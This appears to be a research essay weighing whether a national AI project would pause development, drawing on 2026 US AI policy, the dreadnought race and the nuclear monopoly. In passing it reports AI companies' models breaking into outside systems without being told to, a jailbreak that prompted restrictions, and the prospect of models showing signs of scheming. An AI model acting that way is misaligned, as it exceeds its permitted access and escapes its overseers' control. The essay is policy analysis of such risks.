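On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government should be responsible for. It is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

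The Force could recommend a way to slow development, but its membership makes that less likely. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which want early access to new models. Hegseth, the defense secretary, had already made speed his priority for military AI. The trade commission chairman might care more about protecting the public, though his agency usually handles fraud and unfair competition. Trump did, however, ask for a report on risks as well as opportunities, three weeks after calling the concerns exaggerated.

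Amodei kept pressing for a slowdown, and by December 2 he had published a second essay on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes it as five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The companies could adopt the first three on their own, but a speed limit would be much easier to keep if the government enforced it on everyone.

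### Access, release and development

The administration's actions differed in what they restrained and in the danger they addressed.

| Action | Access | Release | Development | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Early access for the government | Possible delay of up to 30 days | No effect | Misuse by hackers |
| June 12 directive | US nationals only | Restricted a model already released | May have slowed it by excluding foreign staff | Misuse, perhaps also espionage |
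| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Restricted | Delayed for other users | No known effect | Probably misuse |
| September rejection of a slowdown | No effect | No effect | Left the pace to the companies | Competition with China |
| September 29 accord | No effect | No required delay | Voluntary monitoring | Misuse and loss of control |
| Super Intelligence Force | No effect | No effect | No effect before its report | Risks and opportunities in general |

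The White House did not try to slow development in any of these cases. Its strongest measure responded to misuse, and perhaps to espionage. When the companies' own models broke into outside systems, an event much closer to loss of control, it settled for a voluntary accord. An administration that thought loss of control was the greater danger would probably have been stricter about the break-ins than about the jailbreak.

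The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the June directive applied to one company that the administration already disliked, while the accord involved six, including some whose leaders had good relations with it. Restricting all six would have been far more damaging. Officials may also have found a jailbreak easier to understand than a model that misbehaves without anyone telling it to.

### Caution or advantage

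Supporters of a national project can take some encouragement from June. The government restricted a leading model within days of its release, before anyone was hurt, even though the developer objected and the restriction harmed an American company. Officials who acted that fast on a jailbreak might also stop a training run if their own scientists found signs of scheming. In a national project, they would learn of the danger earlier and no company would oppose them.

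The speed of the directive also weakens the case for merging the laboratories, because it suggests the government could make them pause without owning them, as long as it restrained them all at once.

Others can see the same events as an effort to protect the American lead. Trump hesitated over the June order because he feared losing that lead. The final order asked for a third as much access as earlier drafts, and the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The June 12 directive reserved the best models for Americans, and in September Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to beat China. On this view, the government restricts models that foreigners might use but lets developers race if slowing down might help foreigners catch up. A national project run on the same principle would be very secure but would seldom pause development.

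The directive doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, which is an odd result for a policy meant to exploit the model. Excluding Anthropic's foreign researchers would also have slowed one of the companies that the American lead depended on. Albergotti thought the directive might hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials may have acted in a hurry and discovered these problems afterward, which would explain why they partly reversed the directive two weeks later.

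The September decision is better evidence about the fourth premise, because it was about pace. Suppose someone had begun the year thinking it equally likely that the White House would put safety first or would guard its advantage. Either kind of government might have issued the June directive, so it wouldn't change those odds much. But if a government that put safety first had a 30 percent chance of rejecting the September proposal, and one that guarded its advantage had a 90 percent chance, the probability of the first kind would fall from 50 percent to

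(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

or 25 percent. The 30 and 90 are guesses. Someone who thought the proposal was bad for safety, perhaps because China would have ignored it, would put them closer together and learn less from the refusal.

### How much depends on this administration

Some reasons for these decisions were particular to Trump and his advisers, including their dislike of regulation and their quarrel with Anthropic. A president who trusted the laboratories more, or who shared the Biden administration's greater concern about AI's risks, might have accepted, or at least studied, their proposal. But any president would have faced a Chinese rival only months behind and intelligence agencies that wanted the newest models. A successor might therefore be more willing to listen to the laboratories and still decide against a pause.

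Trump's views matter more if a national project begins soon. Aschenbrenner expected one by 2027 or 2028, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. A project on that schedule would make its first decisions about pausing under Trump, who rejected a slowdown in 2026.

Trump might not reject the next one. Garekar thought significant safety legislation or international cooperation unlikely before a major incident, which implies that an incident could change the politics. Trump also changed course quickly without an incident. On May 21 he wouldn't sign an order on AI because he feared it would hinder the American lead, and 22 days later his government was barring foreigners from the country's best models. The government relaxed that restriction after only two weeks, and a four-month pause would have to last about eight times as long.

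## Britain's Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

Earlier governments also had to choose between spending a lead and exploiting it. In 1905 Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world. Over the next nine years it introduced a new kind of battleship that reduced the value of its existing fleet, cut back construction in the hope that Germany would do the same, and outbuilt Germany when it did not.

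### Waiting for rivals to innovate

For much of the nineteenth century, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, let other countries take the risk of trying new designs. France launched La Gloire, the first ocean-going armored warship, in November 1859, with iron plates over a wooden hull. Britain had ordered its reply, HMS Warrior, six months before that launch. Warrior was ready in October 1861, 14 months after the French ship. It had an iron hull and was more than 50 percent larger and about a knot faster.

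*Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) describes this caution as deliberate policy. British-built or British-owned ships carried 80 to 90 percent of ocean trade by the late nineteenth century, so Britain had enough shipyards to build complex warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else. The Navy therefore lost little by building proven designs in batches and waiting to see whether a foreign invention worked, because it could then produce a better version before the inventor had many.

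In 1889 Parliament adopted the two-power standard, which required the British fleet to be at least as strong as those of any two other countries combined, in practice France and Russia. By the end of 1905 Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet, and Britain had settled its main colonial quarrels with France. Even in 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Navy, counted about 50 battleships fit to fight in the main line, nearly all of them older than the dreadnought type.

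Ross writes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that the Royal Navy was far enough ahead in 1905 to stop building battleships for a while, but he doubts that this was politically possible. Members of both houses of Parliament were outraged when the government dropped a single battleship from its 1906 program. A halt would also have hurt the shipyards, which needed regular orders to maintain the capacity that made waiting safe.

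### The new ship

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the Navy's professional head, in October 1904. Battleships then usually carried four 12-inch guns and a variety of smaller ones, and this mix made it hard to direct their fire. HMS Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets and could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as an older battleship. It was the first battleship with turbine engines. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, older ships typically reached 15 to 18 knots and risked breaking down if they kept up full speed for long. Dreadnought could steam continuously at almost 21 knots.

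Portsmouth dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on October 2, 1905, and the Navy commissioned the ship 14 months later. Large warships normally took two years. Fisher saved time by using guns and turrets meant for other ships. Sir William White, a former chief designer of the Navy who disliked Fisher's methods, said the yards could never repeat such a schedule and thought the official cost of £1.68 million was much too low. Ross suggests that Fisher wanted to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programs. People came to call all ships of this type dreadnoughts, and Germany didn't complete its first until the autumn of 1909.

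The new design reduced the value of every older battleship, and Britain had the most of them. In a speech recorded in Hansard (1909), McKenna compared the Navy to a manufacturer whose machinery is going out of date. He said Dreadnought had shortened the older ships' useful life without making them obsolete. One day they would all be scrapped, and Britain's superiority would then depend on dreadnoughts alone. The Spectator (1908) had warned against writing off the old fleet too soon, saying it would be fatal to accept that only dreadnoughts should count.

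### Three years of restraint

The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 inherited a plan to build four large armored ships a year. It began three in its first year, three in its second and two in its third, for a total of eight instead of 12. The Liberals wanted money for old-age pensions and hoped that the Hague peace conference of 1907 would agree to limit armaments. Britain came closest to spending its lead in these years, when it built more slowly than it could have, knowing that Germany might narrow the gap.

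Germany was building to a timetable set by law. Its navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and the law of 1900 doubled that to 38. An amendment in 1906 added six large cruisers. Another in 1908 raised the pace to four large ships a year and cut the official life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements came due sooner. The British government told Parliament that, under these laws, the German fleet of 1920 was to have 38 battleships and 20 armored cruisers, none more than 20 years old (Hansard, 1910).

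Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German program, expected Britain to eventually give up. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, explains that Tirpitz thought the Royal Navy would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of beating a German fleet of 60. He believed Britain could neither afford nor crew that many.

German delegates refused to discuss arms limits at The Hague. In the three years that Britain began eight large armored ships, Germany began 11. It also prepared to build much faster. McKenna said that in early 1907 Germany had at most one or two slips (the sloping berths where shipyards build hulls) that could hold a dreadnought. By March 1909, he said, it had 14, with three more under construction. He told Parliament that the British government had tried to slow the race "by example as well as by precept" and had failed.

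The German laws would probably have produced many of these ships whatever Britain did, so British restraint may not have encouraged Germany to build more, but it certainly didn't persuade Germany to cut back. German officials had reason to distrust this restraint, because it came just after Britain had launched the most powerful battleship in the world, and an agreement to limit fleets to their existing sizes would have left Britain with the largest.

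The new slips also show how a pause can shorten a lead by more than the length of the pause. Arthur Balfour, who had been prime minister when Britain ordered Dreadnought and now led the opposition, complained that Germany had spent the years of British restraint on docks, machinery and slips. A foreign AI developer could likewise spend an American pause building data centers. It would then progress faster after the pause than before it, and the remaining lead would be shorter than the project had planned.

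### The scare of 1909

In March 1908 the Admiralty expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1911, and Britain to have 12. (Battlecruisers had similar guns but were faster and had less armor.) A year later, McKenna announced that German firms were already collecting materials and making guns for ships that were not due to be started yet. He now expected 13 German ships during 1911 and thought there might be 17 by April 1912. He asked Parliament for four new ships at once and for authority to order four more if necessary.

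Balfour thought even this was too hopeful. He calculated that if both countries took two years to build a ship, Germany would have 13 in December 1910 and Britain ten. He recalled that Britain had once been able to wait for a foreign design and still launch a superior ship as soon as the foreign one. "That happy period has gone," he said, because German yards could now build as fast as British ones.

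Opposition politicians and newspapers took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". In July McKenna confirmed the second four ships. According to Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, he said Italy and Austria had each decided to build four dreadnoughts. Winston Churchill, then a minister who wanted to save money, later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economizers had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The navy's annual budget rose from about £35 million to £40.6 million, a total McKenna himself called "gigantic" in Hansard (1910).

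The German ships did not appear on the dates that had alarmed Parliament.

| Date | German ships forecast in March 1909 | German ships in service |
|---|---|---|
| December 1910 | 13 (Balfour) | 5 |
| End of 1911 | 13 (McKenna) | 9 |
| April 1912 | 17 (McKenna's worst case) | 9 |

By July 1909 McKenna could confirm only one German ship that had been started early. In December 1910 Britain had ten ships of the new type, as Balfour had predicted, but Germany had only five, so Britain was ahead when he had expected it to be behind. These totals leave out the Blücher, a German cruiser with smaller guns.

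British leaders had mostly estimated what Germany could build, and then prepared as if it would. In race models, too, overestimating a rival can lead a country to hurry unnecessarily. But McKenna also had an argument that didn't depend on the forecasts. In July he said there was not "the faintest ground for alarm" in having started eight ships to Germany's 11, because Britain was far enough ahead to wait. But if Britain kept building no more than its rival for ten or 15 years, it would lose its superiority as its older ships wore out. Three years of restraint had brought no agreement, and he didn't think it would be safe to continue.

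### Haldane's mission and Churchill's holiday

Both governments still had reason to want an agreement because the ships kept getting more expensive. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, spent two days in Berlin talking to the kaiser, the chancellor and Tirpitz. Britain wanted Germany to cut its naval program substantially, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and to support German claims to more colonies. Neither accepted the other's terms. A few months later, Germany amended its navy law again, adding three battleships and keeping more of its fleet ready for action.

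Churchill, who had taken over the Admiralty in 1911, proposed a different approach in March 1912. Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany and match any German increase, but it would also match any reduction. If Germany built no large ships in 1913, Britain would build none either. He pointed out that by giving up three ships Germany would eliminate five British ones, which was more than it could hope to do in battle. The kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies.

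A building holiday would have been easy to verify, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction for long. But it would have saved Germany money while keeping it behind, and Tirpitz's plan was to catch up. In 2026, Chinese commentators similarly objected to Amodei's slowdown proposal on the grounds that when both sides stop, the leader stays ahead. Germany did not fear its own battleships, but a country that is behind will find such an agreement much more attractive if it also fears the technology.

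The race eased somewhat without a treaty. In a speech on the 1913 budget, reported by The Spectator, Churchill said the two governments now practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next three or four years, though they had made no deal. By then Germany was spending more on its army.

When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Tirpitz had wanted two German battleships for every three British ones, but Germany had fewer than 1.8 for every three. Seligmann adds that Tirpitz had expected to compete only in numbers, while Britain also made each new class bigger, faster and better armed, which made the race more expensive. Judged by its lead in ships, Britain used its advantage well. But it had spent heavily to stay ahead of a country that had been a much weaker naval power in 1905, and the rivalry had helped to make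 the two countries enemies.

### Whether Britain threw away its lead

Critics then and since have accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's lead in battleships. Britain had dozens of older battleships but started the new competition one ship ahead. Brooks (2007), in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?*, argues that Fisher took needless technical risks and abandoned a policy that had served Britain well. As Ross summarizes his case, the Navy could have delayed the escalation with Germany, without endangering the country, by continuing to improve its existing type of battleship.

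Fisher's defenders reply that somebody was about to build an all-big-gun ship anyway. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published plans for a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American lieutenant, Homer Poundstone, proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Japan laid down the Satsuma in 1905. It was meant to carry twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage meant it got only four, along with twelve 10-inch guns, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*. The United States began the South Carolina in December 1906, but its designers had chosen its eight 12-inch guns before anyone had seen what Dreadnought could do.

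The dates support both sides. The South Carolina wasn't finished until early 1910, more than three years after work on it began. A British yard that started a reply a year later and took the usual two years to build it would still have finished first. The policy that produced Warrior would therefore probably have worked again, and Britain's older ships would have kept most of their value for about three more years. But they would have lost it by 1910 anyway. By moving first, Britain became the only country with dreadnoughts until late 1909. It also forced Germany to widen the Kiel Canal before German dreadnoughts could use it to move between the North Sea and Baltic ports, and that work lasted until the summer of 1914.

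Tirpitz first saw the Dreadnought as a great opportunity and later came to regret it, according to the historian Michael Epkenhans, whose view Ferreiro reports in a review of a book on the ship. The new type of ship gave Germany a chance to start nearly level with Britain, but it also made every German battleship far more expensive.

### What Fisher was trying to do

The traditional account comes from Arthur Marder, an American historian whose five volumes on the period began to appear in 1961. In his version, Fisher recognized Germany as the main threat, forced a complacent navy to modernize, and built Dreadnought because British yards could produce such ships faster than anyone else. Marder saw this as a deliberate attempt to gain an advantage from a change that was coming anyway.

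Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, often called revisionists, think Fisher had different aims. Sumida argues that the government could no longer afford enough ships of every kind, so Fisher had to find a cheaper way to maintain naval supremacy. Lambert argues that Fisher planned to defend the home islands with submarines and torpedo craft, and to send fast battlecruisers wherever the empire needed them. In 1904 Fisher wrote that battleships "as we have hitherto known them" were of no use. The next year's program contained one battleship, Dreadnought, and several battlecruisers. Ross, who largely accepts this account, sees Dreadnought as a way to demonstrate turbines and uniform guns and so prepare people for the battlecruiser. But Fisher built it so fast that it was famous two years before the first battlecruiser was ready, and his own committee recommended ordering only battleships in the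 next program.

Matthew Seligmann rejects most of this. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, he objects that revisionists dismiss documents that contradict them as propaganda and assume that the ones they need were destroyed. He accepts that about 98 percent of the Admiralty's registered files are gone, but a missing file is not evidence of what it contained. Fisher put the newest battleships in a Home Fleet facing the North Sea, and his war plans relied on them to fight the German fleet. In *Evolution or Revolution*, which introduces a set of articles on the dispute, Seligmann and Morgan-Owen add that historians should study what the Admiralty did before asking what one admiral may have imagined. They also disagree with Marder, because they think the Navy was adapting gradually and Fisher drew on earlier reforms.

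Seligmann's evidence about the ships is hard to rebut. Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914, which it would not have done if it had abandoned the type. The revisionists could still be right about Fisher's private hopes. If so, Britain entered a battleship race under an admiral who wanted to stop building battleships, because his colleagues, his ministers and the public preferred the ship they already understood. The head of a national AI project might similarly lose control of its direction by showing the government a system more impressive than anything else it had and then asking it to wait for something better.

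### The reason to move first

On Marder's account, and to a lesser extent on the others, Britain moved early because it expected somebody else to do so. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose a leader values keeping its present advantage at 10, making the next jump itself at 7, and letting a rival make it first at 2. If the chance that the rival will jump is *p*, waiting is worth

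10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*

This is less than 7 whenever *p* is above 3/8, or about 38 percent. The leader would then give up an advantage it wants because it doubts it can keep it. If it could answer a rival's jump as quickly as Britain answered La Gloire, being second would do it less harm, and the value of being second might rise from 2 to 6. The leader should then wait unless *p* is above 75 percent. The values are invented, but the comparison suggests that a national project would find restraint easier if it kept enough chips, staff and tested plans in reserve to catch up quickly. Fisher's critics think Britain could still catch up quickly in 1905, but by 1909 Balfour thought it no longer could.

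The calculation leaves out the most important difference between a battleship and a superintelligence, which is that a dreadnought did not endanger the country that built it. If the turbines had failed or the guns had missed, Britain would have wasted several months and the cost of one ship. The Admiralty did not have to worry about losing control of the ship. Britain could lose by waiting too long, and building early was very unlikely to destroy the country, so its leaders had almost no safety reason to delay. Their reasons for restraint were money and diplomacy, and the 1909 scare overcame both.

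The result changes if any jump, by either side, carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Jumping first is then worth 5.6 instead of 7. Being second is worth 1.6 instead of 2, or 4.8 instead of 6 if the leader can catch up quickly. The leader should now wait unless the chance of a rival's jump is above 52 percent, or above 85 percent if the leader can catch up quickly. A government that believed in the danger would have a better reason to wait than Britain had, but it might still jump if it felt sure that its rival was about to.

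British officials could also watch their rival more easily than an AI project could. They could count hulls, and each ship took about two years to build, so they had time to correct a mistake before it mattered. Even so, McKenna's forecast for 1911 was four German ships too high. An AI project would have to judge models that its rival had not released. It would also have less time to discover that an alarm was false, because a few months could decide whether it could pause without losing its lead.

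In one respect, a pause might do less damage to an AI project than to a shipbuilding program. A shipyard without orders loses its workers, and the Admiralty feared that a halt would weaken the industry it relied on. A laboratory that stopped training larger models could keep its chips and researchers busy by moving them to alignment. The money Britain saved through its restraint from 1906 to 1909 helped pay for pensions, not for comparable work on making the next battleship safer to build.

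## How the United States used its nuclear lead

The American lead in nuclear weapons was much larger than Britain's lead in dreadnoughts. For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it stayed well ahead for about two decades after that. Its own scientists also warned its leaders that the technology could endanger everyone, which nobody had said about battleships.

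### Finishing the bomb after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb, started in 1942 as a race against Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that scientists told themselves only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. Germany had practically abandoned its project in 1942, but the Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

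The Manhattan Project now had a far longer lead over Germany than anyone had assumed, yet it sped up. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that the staff never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The government wanted a test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July.

Rotblat resigned. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had doubted for some time that his work was justified but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He had also heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, according to The Independent. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), security officers accused him of spying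 and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore could not start a discussion among them. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that most of those who stayed had simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers.

The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, since thousands of people were dying every week. But scientists who wanted to discuss how to use the bomb had little chance of being heard. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. It warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and that the Soviets could repeat the American work within a few years. It also considered hiding the bomb's existence, so that other countries would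 not know one could be built. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, answered that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through army channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a dissent channel in which every complaint must be resolved, and formal checkpoints where a project must show that continuing is safe. The Manhattan Project had no such checkpoint, so nobody was required to decide whether to continue once the German threat had gone.

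The scientists did investigate one danger to themselves and everyone else. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues studied the problem in more detail and found that the hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Their report, dated a year after the first test, still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

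This was a real precaution, but it took little work. A few physicists did the calculations while everyone else kept building the bomb, and the test took place on July 16. The United States did not delay the bomb for safety, and it used its lead to attack Japan.

### Offering to give up the monopoly

Military leaders expected the monopoly to be temporary. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* predicted that American preeminence would "wane with the passage of time". The chiefs thought the United States was especially vulnerable to atomic attack because its industries were concentrated, so they wanted it to lead the effort to control atomic weapons before other countries had any. But they wrote that progress "should not be hurried", and wanted to share no technical information until effective safeguards existed. They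 saw no realistic way to inspect other countries, and said that even a 99 percent effective system would be no guarantee.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It did not want to submit to inspection and give up its veto while the United States was still armed. American officials were unwilling to give up the bombs in exchange for only a promise.

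The Baruch Plan was the most generous offer the United States made during its nuclear monopoly, but it required the country to give up nothing unless the Soviets accepted. The United States kept making bombs during the talks, and the Army and Navy tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. A better offer might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb. By late 1949, Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, thought the success of that program had made the Baruch Plan outdated.

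The US nuclear stockpile grew slowly at first, but caution had little to do with it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) lists two weapons at the end of 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Many scientists had left Los Alamos after the war, and the reactors that made plutonium were in poor condition. As these problems eased and more efficient designs became available, the total rose to 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950.

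### Misjudging the length of the lead

American officials badly overestimated how long the monopoly would last.

| Who made the forecast | When | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Most American atomic scientists | 1945 | 1949 or 1950 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early 1946 | 5 to 7 years with foreign equipment, 15 to 20 without |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |
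| CIA | August 24, 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had told Congress that the Soviets would need 20 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). Burr points out in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts even repeated the 1953 date in a paper three days before Truman announced the test.

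*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that the CIA's forecasts became more precise over time but less accurate. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and assumed that the Soviets would need about as long for each step as the Americans had. They made too little allowance for spies, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. They also had a report that a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made three to five tons of such calcium a year. The analysts concluded that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to use the calcium.

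In July 1948, the CIA expected the American nuclear monopoly to last another five years, but it lasted 14 months. If a national AI project planned a pause and overestimated its lead by the same proportion, its rival could catch up before a quarter of the expected lead had passed. Analysts who estimate Chinese progress from the number of chips China can buy could repeat the mistake the CIA made when it relied on estimates of Soviet uranium supplies.

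### Deciding against a preventive war

The most extreme way to exploit the monopoly would have been to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Some Air Force officers and a few prominent scientists favored this or came close to favoring it. Truman's government never adopted the idea. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950, the White House disavowed his speech, and Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

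Morality was one reason the United States did not use its nuclear lead to attack the Soviet Union, and military weakness was another. A secret study in May 1949 found that dropping all the atomic bombs in the war plan at the time on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry without forcing it to surrender. The Soviet army might then have occupied much of Western Europe. Aschenbrenner describes superintelligence as a weapon that could disarm an adversary with little loss to the side that has it. Truman had no such weapon, so it is hard to know what he would have done with one.

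The Korean War is better evidence of restraint. In the winter of 1950, Chinese troops drove American forces south in one of the worst retreats in American military history. Truman did not use atomic weapons, although the United States had almost 300 by the Department of Energy's count and the Soviet Union had five, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

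After the Soviet test, the US government considered whether to develop a far more powerful weapon, which its scientists called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Adding deuterium would make the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry. Scientists had worked on it slowly since the war, partly because they couldn't study the reaction in bulk in a laboratory.

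The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out program to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's report of October 30 gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out program (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it, because they feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and spread radioactivity around the world. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build one either. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise, and could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs.

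The same report recommended making more fissionable material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on using small amounts of fusion to strengthen ordinary atomic bombs. The committee wanted the United States to hold back on only one weapon, but this was still the period's clearest proposal to give up part of a lead because a technology was too dangerous.

According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing it at that time. Smyth pointed out that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed.

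### The case for going ahead

Two weeks later, Strauss made his own case in Strauss (1949), *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that the Soviets could probably build the weapon, might already be well on the way, and would not believe an American promise to abstain. He added that reversing such a promise during a crisis might look like preparation for war. In response to the commission's warning to Truman that perhaps ten of the new bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, he cited new studies that put the number at many hundreds. The danger, he wrote, "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior".

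Edward Teller had long thought that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it and the United States could only delay it by a few years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that American restraint would not stop others. In *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development* (1949), they called sole Soviet possession of the bomb "intolerable" and said that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. They also thought it imperative to find out whether the bomb was feasible.

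Both sides thought the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed mainly about how much it would hurt to be second. Oppenheimer's committee thought a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would deter a Soviet Union with a few bigger ones, so the United States could wait even if a Soviet hydrogen bomb was likely. The Joint Chiefs thought being second would be so bad that even a modest chance of it justified hurrying. Officials deciding on an AI pause would disagree in the same way, and those who expect superintelligence to let whoever has it first disarm everyone else would favor hurrying, as the chiefs did.

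### Truman's decision and what followed

On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue its work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He said in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. By Lilienthal's account, the final meeting took seven minutes, and Truman asked whether the Russians could do it.

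Truman's letter to Lilienthal of the same day gave a narrower order. The commission was to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and to set the pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. But Oppenheimer's committee had explained that the only way to establish feasibility was to build the device and set it off. The document that led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered that day, raised the question of whether a feasibility program would prejudge the larger decisions, and in practice it did. Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* shows that the Defense Department, which now had a say over the pace, later asked for the program to be intensified. An AI project could get into the same position if it had to train a more capable model to find out whether that model was dangerous.

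The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, compared American and Soviet nuclear tests in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

| Date | Country | Test | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen device, too cumbersome to be a practical weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
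| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | A few tenths of a megaton |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could be adapted to carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

Joe 4, the Soviet test of August 1953, shocked Americans because it came only nine months after the American Mike test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But Joe 4 could not be scaled up as Mike could, so the real American lead was about three years. Observers compared two achievements that looked similar and concluded that the gap had nearly closed, as they did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

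York argued that Truman could safely have followed his advisers. In his worst plausible case, he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested Joe 4 when they did. The United States would already have had King, which was at least as powerful, and would then have begun a crash program with better computers and more knowledge of fusion than it had in 1950. York thought this program would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, somewhere from two months before the Soviets to five months after them. That difference would have mattered little because the United States would have had thousands of fission bombs. He thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without Mike as evidence that a much better design existed.

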